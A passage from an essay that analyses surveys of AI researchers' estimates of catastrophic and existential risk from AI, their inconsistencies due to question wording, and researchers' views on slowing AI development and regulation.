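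The wording of the question is a bigger weakness. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, another about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances causing it within 100 years. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Yet in 2023 the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general question. No individual was inconsistent, because each saw only one version, but the group's figures contradict each other.

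Other framings produce even larger differences. Researchers in 2024 gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but did not expect machines to be able to replace people in every occupation until 2098. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. Grace doubts that this would happen with researchers, who are used to numbers, and points out that it would be odd to write 5% to mean a tiny fraction. But she concedes that people should treat the figures as rough estimates.

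Surveys of smaller disasters have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. They overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it's still hard to reconcile with Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that killed only 50 people or cost $100 billion, even by 2050.

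### Were the sceptics typical?

Most AI researchers have not been persuaded that the risk of catastrophe is close to zero. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the chance at 1% or less. LeCun and Ng belong in that group. About as many put it at 25% or more, so the sceptics were no more typical than Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is roughly right about the numbers, but a non-expert can still learn from them that belief in near-zero risk is a minority position. Oren Etzioni had claimed the opposite in 2016, based on a poll that asked AAAI fellows only when superintelligence would arrive.

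Many more researchers agreed with the sceptics on policy. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Faster and slower each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%, so nearly two-thirds did not want a slowdown. The share wanting a much slower pace had grown only from 5% to 9% since 2023. LeCun's opposition to a slowdown was therefore close to the majority view at the end of 2024, though most researchers did not share his reason for it.

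Researchers also worried more about other things. In that round, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread was a cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. When Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. People who dismiss the warnings quote that figure, but a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name something else first. The survey also had a response rate of 4%, lower than either of AI Impacts' rounds.

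For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that its users can control and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in Bostrom's argument. The experts who were least worried also knew the least about such concepts.

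Safety advocates like this result because it suggests that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. But people may learn the vocabulary because the argument already alarmed them, while those who first thought it silly seldom read further. Unfamiliarity with the arguments also doesn't explain the views of the leading sceptics. LeCun, for example, had debated instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell in their exchange over the coffee robot, and rejected the argument.

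AI experts are also much more hopeful about AI than the public. In a Pew study published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. But 56% of the experts also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, about the same share as among the public. So experts tend to share the counter-movement's optimism about AI but not its opposition to regulation.

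Nothing in these surveys suggests that the counter-movement has persuaded researchers. Between 2023 and 2024, while it was organising letters and fighting SB 1047, researchers' estimates of the danger rose slightly, and the date by which they expected machines to outperform people moved five years earlier. The most likely cause is the progress of the models. Researchers expected such machines to be 45 years away in 2016 but only 18 years away in 2024, which weakened Ng's argument that the problem was too distant to work on.

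These answers predate the events of 2026, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading laboratories, which now publish less at academic conferences. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. More than half also thought that reaching human-level AI would take a further breakthrough, as LeCun has long argued. With only 103 people, any of these shares could be off by as much as ten points by chance alone, so it will take a new round of the AI Impacts survey to show whether the events of the summer turned a third of researchers into a majority.
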